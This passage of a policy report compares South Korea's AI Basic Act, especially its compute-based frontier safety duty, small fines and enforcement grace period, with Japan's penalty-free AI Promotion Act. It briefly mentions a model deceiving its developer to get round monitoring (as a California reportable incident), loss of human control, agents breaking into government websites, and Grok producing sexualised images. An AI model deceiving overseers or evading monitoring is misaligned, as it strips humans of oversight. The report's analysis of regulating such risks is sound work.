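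BSA objects that the fine-tuner would have to assess risks from training it had no part in, without access to the original data or test results. It wants MSIT to limit the fine-tuner's duty to risks from its own changes. This would be fairer to the fine-tuner, but nobody would have a duty under Article 32 for the first 95% of the training.

According to Baker Botts, the draft guideline's methods for calculating a company's total included theoretical estimates, empirical or statistical estimates, and hardware logs. A theoretical estimate can use a common rule of thumb for language models, which is about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a piece of text) in training. By that rule, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. The hardware-log method is like the chip calculation above, but uses recorded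 times and speeds.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in September 2025 that process-based requirements such as compute thresholds were more likely to add paperwork than real accountability. Article 32 will add little paperwork for Korean companies for now, because most developers near the threshold are foreign. Those developers already have to write similar documents for the EU and California.

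### The claim that no model qualifies

The Korea Herald reported in January 2026 that the government believed no existing AI model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. This is easy to believe for Korean models, given the number of chips needed, but hard to reconcile with public estimates of the compute used to train foreign ones.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, six months before the Korean duty began. This outside estimate could be well off, but Grok 4 would fall below the Korean threshold only if the figure were five times too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. So at least one model probably met the compute condition when the government said that none qualified.

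The technology condition can't explain this by itself, because some model is always the most advanced. The technology and compute conditions together could explain it if the most advanced models had all been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. That is possible, since developers do find more efficient training methods, but The Korea Herald doesn't report officials making this argument.

The risk condition is the most likely explanation. Officials may have thought that existing models, however large, did not yet threaten broad and serious harm. This would not directly contradict the text South Korea signed at Seoul, which described what frontier models might become able to do. But on this reading the duty is circular, because Article 32 requires a company to find out how dangerous its model is only if the model is already known to be dangerous. The compute condition alone should avoid this problem,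 because officials can apply it before anybody has tested the model.

A more charitable explanation is that developers rarely publish their training compute, and MSIT may not have wanted to treat outside estimates as fact. The January statement would then mean only that no company had shown that its model qualified. The Korea Herald's article gives this some support, because it describes the criteria as technical thresholds, such as cumulative compute, that very few models would meet, and does not mention a judgement about danger.

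The government also said in January that no domestic service counted as high-impact AI, although fully autonomous vehicles might later. Of the Act's three sets of rules, only the transparency rules for generative AI clearly applied to Korean products at the start.

MSIT does not appear to have named a covered model since then. In August 2026 BSA discussed Article 32 in detail and wrote of businesses having to "prepare for obligations", but mentioned none that already had them. OpenAI is a BSA member, so BSA would have had good reason to raise such a case. Kim's November 2026 article explains the duty and the three conditions but names no model either. A covered model could still exist, because each company determines for itself whether it is covered and then files with the minister, and that filing could stay confidential.

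Incidents like the one in Australia make the January position harder to maintain, because a developer whose agents break into government websites will struggle to argue that its models pose no broad risk. MSIT may also change the test. In March 2026 it launched a working group on improving the Act, and BSA, which takes part in the group, expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion.

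### Where the compute clause came from

The duty postdates the Seoul summit. The AI Basic Act merged 19 bills, all introduced in the 22nd National Assembly, according to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note on the vote by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. That Assembly's term began on 30 May 2024, eight days after the summit ended. Opposition members sponsored twelve of the bills, governing party members sponsored five, and the two sides sponsored two together. The list of sponsors does not show who first proposed basing the duty on compute.

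Although the clause came after the summit, the EU's AI Act is a more likely model for it. The Act already used a compute figure, and IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* says that the Korean law drew on international discussions, including the EU Act. The texts that governments signed at Seoul mention severe risks and thresholds, but not training compute. The summit may still have made the clause easier to propose.

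The science ministry gave the duty little prominence. Its December 2024 press release on the Act's passage began by listing new institutions, support for industry, and measures to build trust in high-impact and generative AI. The list left out the duty, which was the part of the Act closest to what ministers had discussed at the summit seven months earlier.

On 8 September 2025, MSIT released its first draft of the decree, which set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The draft notice that followed that month already contained the technology and risk conditions. Because the test was narrow from the first published drafts, it doesn't look like a retreat from a stricter proposal. The drafts came after the US administration changed, so American policy could have influenced them, but so could the ministry's long-standing preference for minimal regulation.

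The government amended the decree in July 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the proposals, which included a wider definition of groups with poor access to AI and a new procedure for public purchasing. In August, BSA still gave the threshold as 10^26 FLOP.

### The EU and California

South Korea uses the same compute threshold as California but adds conditions that make the duty easier for developers to avoid. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above a lower threshold poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), so Korean officials' claim that their own frontier duty is a world first is doubtful. California's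 SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. The incidents developers must report under it include deaths or injuries from loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. South Korea's draft names neither type of incident. Californian developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. MSIT proposes 24 hours for every first report, though there may not yet be any model subject to the rule.

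## How South Korea softened enforcement of the AI Basic Act

MSIT can fine a company for ignoring the safety duty in Article 32 only if the company also disobeys a corrective order, and the fine is capped at 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars). Since January 2026, the ministry has also generally held off on the investigations that would lead to such an order. The National Assembly wrote the small fine into the Act in December 2024. The pause on investigations came later and was not in the ministry's plan four months before the Act took effect.

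### From a breach to a fine

If a developer never assesses the risks of a model that meets every condition in Article 32, the science minister can open a "fact-finding investigation" under Article 40 on learning of the suspected breach. Shin & Kim say an outside report or complaint is also enough to open one. If officials find a breach, the minister can order the company to correct it or suspend the service. A company that obeys pays no fine, however long the breach lasted. If it disobeys, MSIT can fine it under Article 43, as Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* explains.

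A company can also be fined, without first receiving an order, for failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI or, if it is a large foreign company, for failing to appoint a local representative. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists these two failures and ignoring an order as the grounds for a fine. Cooley also lists refusing a government inspection. If Chambers' list is complete, a company could refuse an inspection without risking a fine until the minister issued an order.

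Somewhat oddly, a start-up that fails to tell customers its chatbot is an AI risks an immediate fine, while a developer that never checks whether its model could help someone make a weapon gets a chance to fix the problem before being fined.

A suspension order could cost a company far more than the fine, because it would lose its Korean customers while the order lasted. But a company that defied the order and kept its service running would face the same 30 million won fine. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a foreign company fined for defying an order may also have to appoint a local representative, if it wasn't already required to have one.

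### How small the fine is

One test for whether a company must appoint a local representative is whether its worldwide revenue was at least 1 trillion won (about 662 million dollars) in the previous year. For a company with exactly that revenue, the maximum fine equals 0.003% of the year's total, or about 16 minutes of revenue. A developer that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations is probably larger, so the fine would be an even smaller share of its revenue.

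Korean privacy law is much harsher than the AI Basic Act. Mondaq's *Amendments To Korea's Personal Information Protection Act* (2026) reports that penalties are generally capped at 3% of total revenue, but that since 11 September 2026 the cap has been 10% for repeated or very large violations. The 10% cap also applies when a company ignores a corrective order and a data leak follows.

| Law | Maximum fine | For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won |
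| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Basic Act | 30 million won | 30 million won |
| Privacy law, general ceiling | 3% of total revenue | 30 billion won |
| Privacy law, repeated or serious cases | 10% of total revenue | 100 billion won |

The privacy regulator used these powers in June 2026, when it fined the online retailer Coupang 624.7 billion won over a leak that affected about 37.6 million people. That fine was more than 20,000 times the maximum under the AI Basic Act. In July it fined TikTok 10.3 billion won, so foreign companies aren't exempt in practice. South Korea is evidently willing to fine technology companies heavily, so the AI Basic Act's low maximum looks like a choice. But the privacy fines followed a series of large leaks, and nothing comparable had happened with AI when the Assembly passed the Act.

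### What the grace period suspends

The grace period began when the Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and lasts at least a year. Accounts differ on what it suspends. Cooley, writing that month, mentions only fines. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026), published the day before the Act took effect, reported that it also covered investigations. The International Trade Administration agrees, and Shin & Kim list corrective orders among the measures MSIT has deferred.

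Much of the disagreement between accounts comes from a change in MSIT's plan. At a briefing on 17 September 2025, MSIT said it would defer fines but could still investigate companies and issue corrective orders (Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*). By January it had extended the pause to investigations. This wider pause is the one in force, so accounts that mention only fines are incomplete.

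This matters more than the fines because, under the September plan, MSIT could have asked a developer for its risk assessment, found it inadequate and ordered a better one without fining anyone. Now MSIT will generally not start that process.

The duties still apply. MSIT runs a help desk, publishes guidelines and, on request, tells companies whether their product counts as high-impact AI. It can investigate and impose fines during the grace period in exceptional cases of serious social harm. The International Trade Administration gives loss of life and human-rights violations as examples.

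This exception is poorly suited to frontier risk. Article 32 is supposed to make developers identify dangers before anyone is hurt, but failing to assess risks does not directly cause deaths, so officials would normally have to wait until a danger the assessment should have identified had caused harm.

MSIT has set a minimum length for the grace period but no end date. In September 2025 it said the period might vary by industry and company size. As of early November 2026, it does not appear to have set conditions for an extension or announced whether enforcement would begin in January 2027. Companies therefore can't tell whether they have three months left or several years.

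### Who asked for a softer law

Korean businesses began pushing back against parts of the Act soon after it passed. At a National Assembly hearing in February 2025, industry objected to the rules on high-impact AI and watermarks and to the ministry's power to investigate. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* included the demand for a grace period of two to three years.

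The softening began before Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June. In April the government said it might ease the investigation clause through the enforcement decree (Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*). The draft decree, which followed on 8 September, let officials skip an investigation if they already had enough evidence, or if a complainant was seeking personal gain or trying to obstruct officials.

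At a parliamentary audit on 29 October 2025, Hwang Jeonga, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, argued that the provisions on investigations and fines could hold back industry. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that start-ups felt real pressure over investigations and that he was considering a grace period for them, Asia Business Daily reported. Less than three months later, he had granted one to companies of all sizes.

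The ministry gave business only part of what it wanted. After a public comment period in November and December, it rejected calls to suspend the duties and kept the decree largely as drafted (Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The comments covered definitions, transparency, safety duties and high-impact AI.

The best-known evidence for the start-ups' case is a survey of 101 local AI start-ups by the Startup Alliance, which represents such firms. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) reports that 98% had no system in place to comply with the Act and nearly half said they were unfamiliar with its details. Lim Jung-wook, the group's co-head, asked, "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" President Lee urged lawmakers to listen to industry's concerns.

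The survey shows that many small companies were unprepared, but not how much compliance would cost them or how many of the 101 had any serious duties under the Act. The sample is small, and the group that commissioned the survey was campaigning on the subject. It has almost no bearing on Article 32, which is very unlikely to apply to a start-up. The survey supports help for small firms, and perhaps a delay for them, but not a pause for the world's biggest developers.

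Large American companies had different complaints. CCIA (2025), a Washington technology trade association, wanted the decree to separate the duties of developers from those of companies that put AI into their own services, and to define "user" as the person who finally receives the product. It also raised concerns about transparency, impact assessments and the scope of high-impact AI. These are mostly requests for clarity, and some are reasonable, since a developer can't control everything its customers build. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank that criticised the compute threshold, went further. It praised the Act's measures to promote industry but argued that "blunt regulatory mandates" could undermine them.

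There is less evidence that US trade officials caused the softening. Mok expected the law to "not sit well" with the US government while the two countries were negotiating over tariffs, but he cites no American demand to change it. The International Trade Administration's page gives exporters practical advice and describes the Act as more flexible than the EU's. American officials may have pressed the ministry privately, but domestic pressure is enough to explain the softening. Korean companies had been publicly asking for the pause since February 2025, and a governing-party lawmaker took up their case.

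Some Korean commentators cited Europe as a reason for caution. *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025), a December editorial in Financial News, pointed out that the EU was easing its rules. Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, notes in an August 2026 iNews24 column that the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027. But *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo, 2026) reports that the EU also gained powers that August to enforce its duties on general-purpose models and punish breaches. Europe delayed the rules on sensitive uses but went ahead with enforcement on the models closest to frontier risk, whereas South Korea paused enforcement for both.

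### Whether the Act was designed not to bite

The sharpest criticism came in September 2025 from privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, whose *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the Act "largely an empty shell". Min quotes MSIT documents that describe the grace period's aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". He also points to the small fine, the high compute threshold, the ministry's decision not to add new categories of high-impact AI, and a rule that exempts companies from taking separate measures when the original developer has already met its obligations.

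Not all of Min's argument holds up. He expected a grace period of several years, but the ministry has so far committed to at least one. He also objects that only very large foreign firms must appoint a local representative, but those firms are the most likely to train frontier models, so the limit hardly weakens Article 32. His points about the fine and the moratorium are stronger.

MSIT responds that guidance has to come before punishment. An official told reporters at the September briefing that the rules were "a guide to help the industry adapt to the new system", and promised consulting and financial support for smaller companies. This is a fair argument when a law is new and its terms are vague. MSIT published its safety guideline on the day the Act took effect, so a fine the following week would have punished companies for misreading rules they had just received. Frederico Costa, who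 leads AI policy in Asia for Amazon Web Services, which benefits from the delay, called guidance first "the right order" in October 2026 and said he often cites South Korea to other governments (Shim Jae-min's 2026 Newspim article).

But the argument explains the pause on fines much better than the pause on investigations. An investigation that ends in a request for changes is a form of guidance, and it would show officials where companies were going wrong. MSIT seems to have agreed in September 2025. The argument is weaker still for Article 32, which could apply only to a few rich developers. MSIT had said the grace period could vary with company size, so it could have protected start-ups while keeping its power to question those developers.

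The evidence is mixed on whether the ministry intended to enforce the law. Its refusal to suspend the duties when businesses asked suggests that it did, as does its August 2026 draft, which would make incident reporting stricter. But the binding notice on compliance was still a draft seven months after the duty began, which makes the ministry's "guidance first" policy less convincing.

The fine is a separate matter because guidance cannot raise it. The Assembly set it with support from both main parties before the Trump administration took office, so the law had weak penalties from the start. The pause on investigations is a real but limited retreat from what officials had planned. MSIT's account will look honest if it starts investigating in 2027, but Min will have been close to right if the ministry extends the pause for everybody without saying what would end it.

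### Amendments, ethics principles and plans for 2027

The National Assembly passed an amendment to the AI Basic Act on 30 December 2025, before the original Act had taken effect. Parts of the amendment took effect on 22 January 2026 and the rest on 21 July, together with an amended decree. Some reports date new AI rules to July, but South Korea neither tightened the law nor started enforcing it then. According to Shin & Kim, the July measures allow public support for people who struggle to afford AI services, use a state venture fund to back AI start-ups, and let universities and companies set up AI research institutes with government help.

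The Act's official table of contents is consistent with this. In the version published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the added articles (17-2, 22-2 and 22-3) are all in the chapter on developing AI and its industry. The chapters on trust and on penalties have none.

In August 2026 the government also announced national ethics principles. They have three core values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles, including safety, accountability and transparency. The safety principle asks for risk management suited to a system's purpose. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, as saying that "there are no sanctions for not following them". An unnamed industry official said companies had to do these things anyway. The government plans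 checklists for particular sectors. In Lee's account, "sustainability of humanity" means that AI should benefit future generations as well as the present one, rather than protection from catastrophic risk.

MSIT's main plan for early 2027 is to finish revising its guidelines on which products count as high-impact AI and what their operators must do. The target is January and the deadline is mid-2027. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in September 2026 that companies had made only about ten requests for a ruling on whether their product was high-impact. Perhaps few companies think theirs is, or they may see little reason to ask while nobody is investigating. Bae told the paper that South Korea was in no position to slow AI development, and spoke instead of combining responsibility with speed.

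Business still wants the Act loosened further. On 29 October 2026 the Korean federation of big business asked for 19 changes, complaining that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services sold to customers, the Busan Ilbo reported. Lee Kwang-wook reads the law differently, at least in part. He says an employer does not become an AI business operator just because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents.

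Some lawmakers want stricter rules for dangerous models. Ahn Se-jun's 2026 iNews24 article, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and about nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that the current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for high-risk models. Article 32 was meant to provide that system, so they either overlooked it or thought it too weak. Another bill, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do.

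The National Assembly's science committee has moved faster on promoting AI. On 22 September it passed a different amendment by Kim Hyun, which requires public bodies to share AI training data (SBS's *김현 대표 발의한 'AI·데이터 혁신 3법' 과방위 통과*).

On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee approved common rules for future AI legislation. Ministries should normally amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. According to OhmyNews, they should respond at once where officials have confirmed a risk to life, physical safety or basic rights and the law clearly has a gap. Like the exception to the grace period, this applies only after someone has confirmed the danger, and MSIT has mostly stopped using its power to investigate. The committee is also setting up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan.

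## How Japan's AI Promotion Act works without penalties

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, officials can study AI, issue guidelines and advise companies. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no fine or other punishment for those that refuse. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025 and the first parts took effect on 4 June, according to the Japanese government's one-page summary of the Act. The rest took effect by September. South Korea's law does include a small fine, but the government held off imposing it.

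In February 2024, volunteers from a team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) drafted a stricter law for developers of the largest models, with inspections and criminal penalties. Less than six weeks before the Seoul summit, the party asked the government to build on that draft.

### What the Act requires, and of whom

The Act covers AI in general. Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), defines AI-related technology as technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, along with the systems that use it to process information. A frontier model therefore has the same legal status as a program that sorts parcels. The Act has no compute threshold and no equivalent of South Korea's category of high-impact AI.

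The basic principles in Article 3 are mostly about promoting AI. Under them, Japan should keep the ability to develop AI at home, make its AI industries more competitive and take a leading role in international cooperation. One paragraph covers harm, with crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples. The article mentions national security as a reason to promote AI. It does not mention weapons or loss of human control, although a vice-minister had represented Japan when ministers adopted a statement on both in Seoul a year earlier.

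The Act gives responsibilities to everyone from the national government to ordinary citizens, who are to "deepen their understanding and interest" in AI. The wording is strongest for businesses. Under Article 7, a company that uses AI in its products, services or other business "must cooperate" with the government's measures, while universities and other research institutes need only "endeavor" to do so. The Act doesn't define cooperation or set a deadline for it.

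That difference in wording could matter for frontier AI. A foreign company selling a chatbot in Japan looks like a business under Article 7. A laboratory that has trained a powerful model but has no product yet looks more like a research institute, so its duties to the government may be weaker at the stage when dangerous abilities first appear. South Korea's law has a similar gap, because it excludes internal use for experiments and testing.

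### The headquarters and the plan

The Act creates an AI Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all the other ministers are members. The Cabinet Office handles its administration. The headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents and explanations. It can also ask private companies for cooperation when it finds this "particularly necessary", but it has no power to compel them.

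The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet approves and the prime minister publishes. The plan directs the work of ministries and doesn't change companies' legal duties. The Cabinet can revise it without a new law, and approved the first plan on 23 December 2025 and the second in July 2026. South Korea can also amend its decree without a parliamentary vote, but unlike Japan's plan, the decree can impose detailed requirements on companies.

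At its third meeting, on 19 December 2025, the headquarters adopted the guidelines and the draft of the first plan exactly as proposed. The meeting lasted ten minutes, according to the minutes. An expert panel had already worked on the guidelines, and the ministers evidently had little left to argue about.

### What happens when a company refuses

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to a power over individual companies. Under it, officials collect information about AI in Japan and abroad, analyse cases where wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed people's rights, and consider how to respond. Based on the results, they give businesses and others guidance, advice and information, "or take other necessary measures".

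Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may publish the name of a company that violates its obligations, if officials think it necessary. The Act has no clause about naming companies. The most likely basis is its phrase about other necessary measures, which is vague enough to cover many actions. The harm from being named would depend on how much the company cares about its reputation in Japan.

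Suppose testers abroad discover that a chatbot popular in Japan gives real help with making a pathogen. Nobody in Japan has been harmed yet, so officials have no infringement to analyse, but they could still open a study because Article 16 also allows general research. They could ask the developer for its test results, citing Article 7. If the developer sent nothing, they could advise it to add safeguards and then perhaps publish its name. The Act does not let them seize documents, inspect the company or order it to withdraw the chatbot. South Korea's science minister can order a company to suspend a service, though the ministry is mostly not using that power for now.

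The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill presents the Act as an addition to the criminal code and the laws for particular industries, which do have penalties. A person who used a chatbot to plan an attack would be subject to criminal law, but the developer's legal position would be much less clear.

### The guidelines of December 2025

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. The result is the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). It sets out Japan's general approach to "appropriateness", then what research institutes and businesses in particular should do, beginning with AI governance, meaning a company's internal arrangements for managing AI. An earlier outline lists human-centredness, fairness, safety and transparency among the elements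 of appropriateness.

According to the draft, the guidelines give no single definition of appropriateness and set no absolute level that everyone must reach. Each organisation is to act voluntarily, based on what its AI can do, what it uses the AI for, and its role in society. A hospital and a model developer can therefore reach quite different conclusions about what they should do under the guidelines.

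The guidelines set no minimum standard for testing. This makes sense for a text addressed to a whole country, but it weakens the threat of publishing names. Officials who wanted to name a frontier developer for poor testing would have no minimum to cite when explaining how it had fallen short. Refusing to answer questions would be a clearer failure to cooperate.

The Japan Association of New Economy (2025), a business federation led by Mikitani Hiroshi, supported voluntary action but complained that a voluntary system needs industry's help and that a consultation of about a week was too short to get it. The federation wanted a month. The government had consulted on the outline from 21 to 27 November and on the full draft from 5 to 11 December, and it adopted the final text eight days later.

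The government has since tried to publicise the guidelines. On 3 March 2026 it sent the Japan Hospital Association a circular asking it to pass them on to its members, and described their purpose as prompting "voluntary and active" efforts. Such circulars can reach hospitals, banks and manufacturers through their associations, but may be less useful for reaching developers in California.

### The request to X over Grok

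A dispute in January 2026 is one example of how a foreign AI company responds to a Japanese government request. Users of Elon Musk's social network X had used Grok, its AI system, to make sexualised images of real people. On 16 January Onoda Kimi, the minister for economic security and AI strategy, said that the government had asked X to make immediate improvements and that the company had not replied (The Vibes, *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns*, 2026). Kwaak (*Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action*, 2026) called this Japan's sternest warning yet and reported a threat of "all possible measures".

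The company had already changed Grok by then. On 14 January, having introduced narrower limits the week before, it announced that it had blocked all X users, including paying ones, from editing images of real people in revealing clothing (Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). The change followed widespread criticism and action by regulators in several other countries. Japan's request may have added to the pressure, but there's no sign that it was decisive. The company fixed Grok worldwide without answering the minister, so it hasn't shown much regard for the duty to cooperate.

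The reports don't connect the request to Article 16, so it may not have been a formal use of the Act. The request carried no penalty, but Japan still got all or most of what it wanted, probably because many governments and users wanted the same thing.

The government would find it harder to press a frontier developer over its failings in this way. Anyone with an account could see what Grok was producing, but a model's ability to help with a weapon may be visible only to its developer and a few testers. The government could also back its threat with other laws, because Japanese officials can respond to sexual deepfakes with the criminal code, the law on child pornography and the law on online platforms.

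### The draft of February 2024

The LDP set up a project team on AI in January 2023 under the lawmaker Taira Masaaki. In February 2024 four lawyers and a law professor from its working group presented *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a draft on legal governance for responsible AI (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024). They proposed a Basic Act for Promoting Responsible AI. The law firm Atsumi & Sakai called it a private proposal aimed at "particularly powerful" generative AI (*Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law*, 2024).

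The state would first designate the companies it covered, which would be developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) of a certain size and purpose. The drafters hadn't settled how to measure size. They suggested the number of parameters or the amount of training data, and asked whether companies should have to notify the government themselves. Each designated developer would have to set up systems to:

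- test its AI in especially risky areas, using its own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with other companies and the government
- invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- let users know when they are dealing with generative AI
- publish what its AI can and cannot do
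- promote research on AI's risks to society

The drafters took this list from the voluntary commitments that American developers made to the White House in 2023. They dropped only the eighth commitment, on using frontier AI to solve society's greatest problems. The American text on testing mentions biological and cyber risks.

Companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards, and the state would check compliance. Developers would report regularly to the government or to a third party such as J-AISI. The government would publish its assessment and could ask for corrections. If a developer neglected its duties or had an incident, officials could demand reports and enter its premises. A breach could lead to surcharges and criminal penalties, though the drafters did not set the amounts.

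This proposal would have been Japan's closest match to the Seoul agenda. In some respects it was closer than South Korea's Article 32, because the state would have decided which companies were covered, while South Korea leaves companies to work out whether they qualify. But none of the seven duties required companies to hold back a model that was too dangerous to release, which the companies at Seoul promised to do three months later.

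The drafters' best argument was that Japan could lack information about AI risks if it alone had no binding law. They described two scenarios. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offers a frontier model in Japan, and the government knows too little about its training data or security to assess the risk. In the second, an American or European developer voluntarily shares information with Tokyo in normal times, but when something goes wrong, it deals first with the regulators who have legal power over it. Japan then gets its information later and in less detail, and the damage spreads.

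### The governing party's request

The LDP took up the idea in its *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), a white paper of 11 April. Its project team wanted Japan to be the world's most "AI-friendly" country and to normally manage risk through guidelines. For AI models with extremely large risks, it asked the government to create the minimum necessary legal framework, drawing on the volunteers' draft. The paper noted that experts were already warning that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, with destructive results. Yoshua Bengio had spoken to the team about policy for advanced AI on 7 March, in a session with Matsuo Yutaka, a professor at the University of Tokyo.

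Loss of control was part of Japan's domestic debate before the Seoul summit, although Japan's leader didn't mention it there. But the white paper was a party document, and the government had not committed to its proposals.

### The expert group's choice

In the summer of 2024 the government set up a study group on AI rules under its AI Strategy Council. Matsuo chaired both. The two bodies published their interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025. They recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary action, and limiting new regulation to problems that companies could not be expected to solve on their own.

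Supporters of the earlier draft had a say in this. Tonomura and the law professor Ikegai Naoto sat on the study group, and Okada sat on the council. Five of the study group's fourteen members came from companies or industry associations, and one came from a consumer organisation. The group heard from fifteen researchers, companies and other bodies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, but not from Bengio. This doesn't prove that industry changed the outcome, but it does show that the group drew most on industry's experience.

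The group accepted part of the drafters' argument about information. It pointed out that most generative AI in Japan comes from foreign companies, and it wanted rules that clearly covered them. It also thought the government should investigate serious incidents, give advice and tell the public what it found, and that this work needed a law because it depended on companies' cooperation. The group did not propose a way to force companies to cooperate.

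| | Draft by LDP team volunteers, February 2024 | Expert group, February 2025 | AI Promotion Act, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has duties | Designated developers of large foundation models | AI businesses in general, expressly including foreign ones | Businesses that use AI, with no express mention of foreign ones |
| Main duty | Seven safety measures | Voluntary action under guidelines, and help with government studies | Cooperation with government measures |
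| How officials get information | Regular reports, inspections | Surveys and incident investigations | Studies under Article 16 |
| What follows a refusal | Surcharges and criminal penalties | Existing laws where they apply | Guidance, advice and "other necessary measures" |

The group's report listed the risks of AI beside the main laws that apply to each. For computer viruses, it listed the criminal code and the law on unauthorised access, and for self-driving cars, several laws. For the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence, it listed "none". This is hard to reconcile with the group's wish to rely on existing laws, and the group proposed no specific rule to fill the gap.

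Frontier AI risk may have seemed too distant to regulate yet. The report describes artificial general intelligence as something some people expect in future. It leaves room for new rules if risks emerge that current law can't handle, and recommends that the ministries concerned keep considering AI's use in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This postpones the question of whether frontier models need rules, which is easier to defend than saying they need none.

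The group was also unsure about compute thresholds. Other countries use training compute or the number of users to decide whom to regulate, but developers had begun to produce capable models that did not depend on scale, so the group wanted to think more about the right criteria. The objection is fair, though the 2024 draft did not depend on a threshold.

### Whether Washington changed Tokyo's mind

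The 2024 draft argued that the United States, the EU and China were all moving towards binding rules, and it copied its list of duties from an American one. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, two weeks before the expert group finished, and the group mentioned this in its report.

But the group had discussed a draft of the report on 26 December 2024, and a Cabinet Office outline of the bill from the same month already had the Act's basic shape, with principles, responsibilities for businesses, a basic plan and a headquarters. The government had therefore chosen a light approach before American policy changed. Officials may have expected that change after Trump won the election in November, but they had their own reasons for the approach, and Japan had preferred guidance to law well before the election.

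The LDP changed its position. In April 2024 it asked for a law on the most dangerous models, but the law parliament passed thirteen months later does not single them out. The party has not clearly returned to the idea. Its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, published on 19 May 2026, proposes in one heading a move from "the strength of regulation" to "designing trust".

### How well the case for soft law fits frontier AI

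Soft law, meaning guidelines and other rules that nobody can enforce in court, can change quickly. The expert group argued that laws with penalties need precise definitions, which take time to write and go out of date. This is true, and the Cabinet's second Basic Plan shows how fast the Japanese system can move. But the 2024 draft would have addressed this problem by putting general duties in the law and leaving the details to industry standards, which can also change quickly.

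The group also believed that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new regulation might make them hesitate over research and products it doesn't forbid. It worried that this would damage Japan's competitiveness. Cabinet Office figures help explain the concern. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion in Japan, which ranked twelfth, and about $67 billion in the United States. In Japan, 9% of people used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China.

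These are good reasons not to regulate every company that uses AI, but weaker reasons for having no binding duties on a handful of frontier developers, nearly all foreign. A law limited to the largest models would not have applied to most Japanese companies. It might have led some foreign developers to release products later in Japan, which would matter because the country already uses AI less than others do. Nobody on the expert group estimated how much harm such delays would do.

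The group also argued that even a law without penalties can influence companies, in Japan and abroad, by stating their responsibilities. It had incentives in mind too, such as benefits for companies that get their AI certified and government purchasing guidelines that reward safer products. These incentives could influence a company that wants Japanese customers, but they would do little about a developer that had decided not to discuss a dangerous capability. X's silence in January 2026 is not encouraging, though it is only one case.

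The drafters' second scenario has become more plausible since 2024. The EU and California now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and South Korea has drafted a similar rule. Japan's Act has no such requirement. In an emergency, a developer would be legally required to notify other authorities but not the Japanese government, which would have to rely on goodwill, its allies and whatever the company had already published voluntarily under the Hiroshima process.

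## The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework

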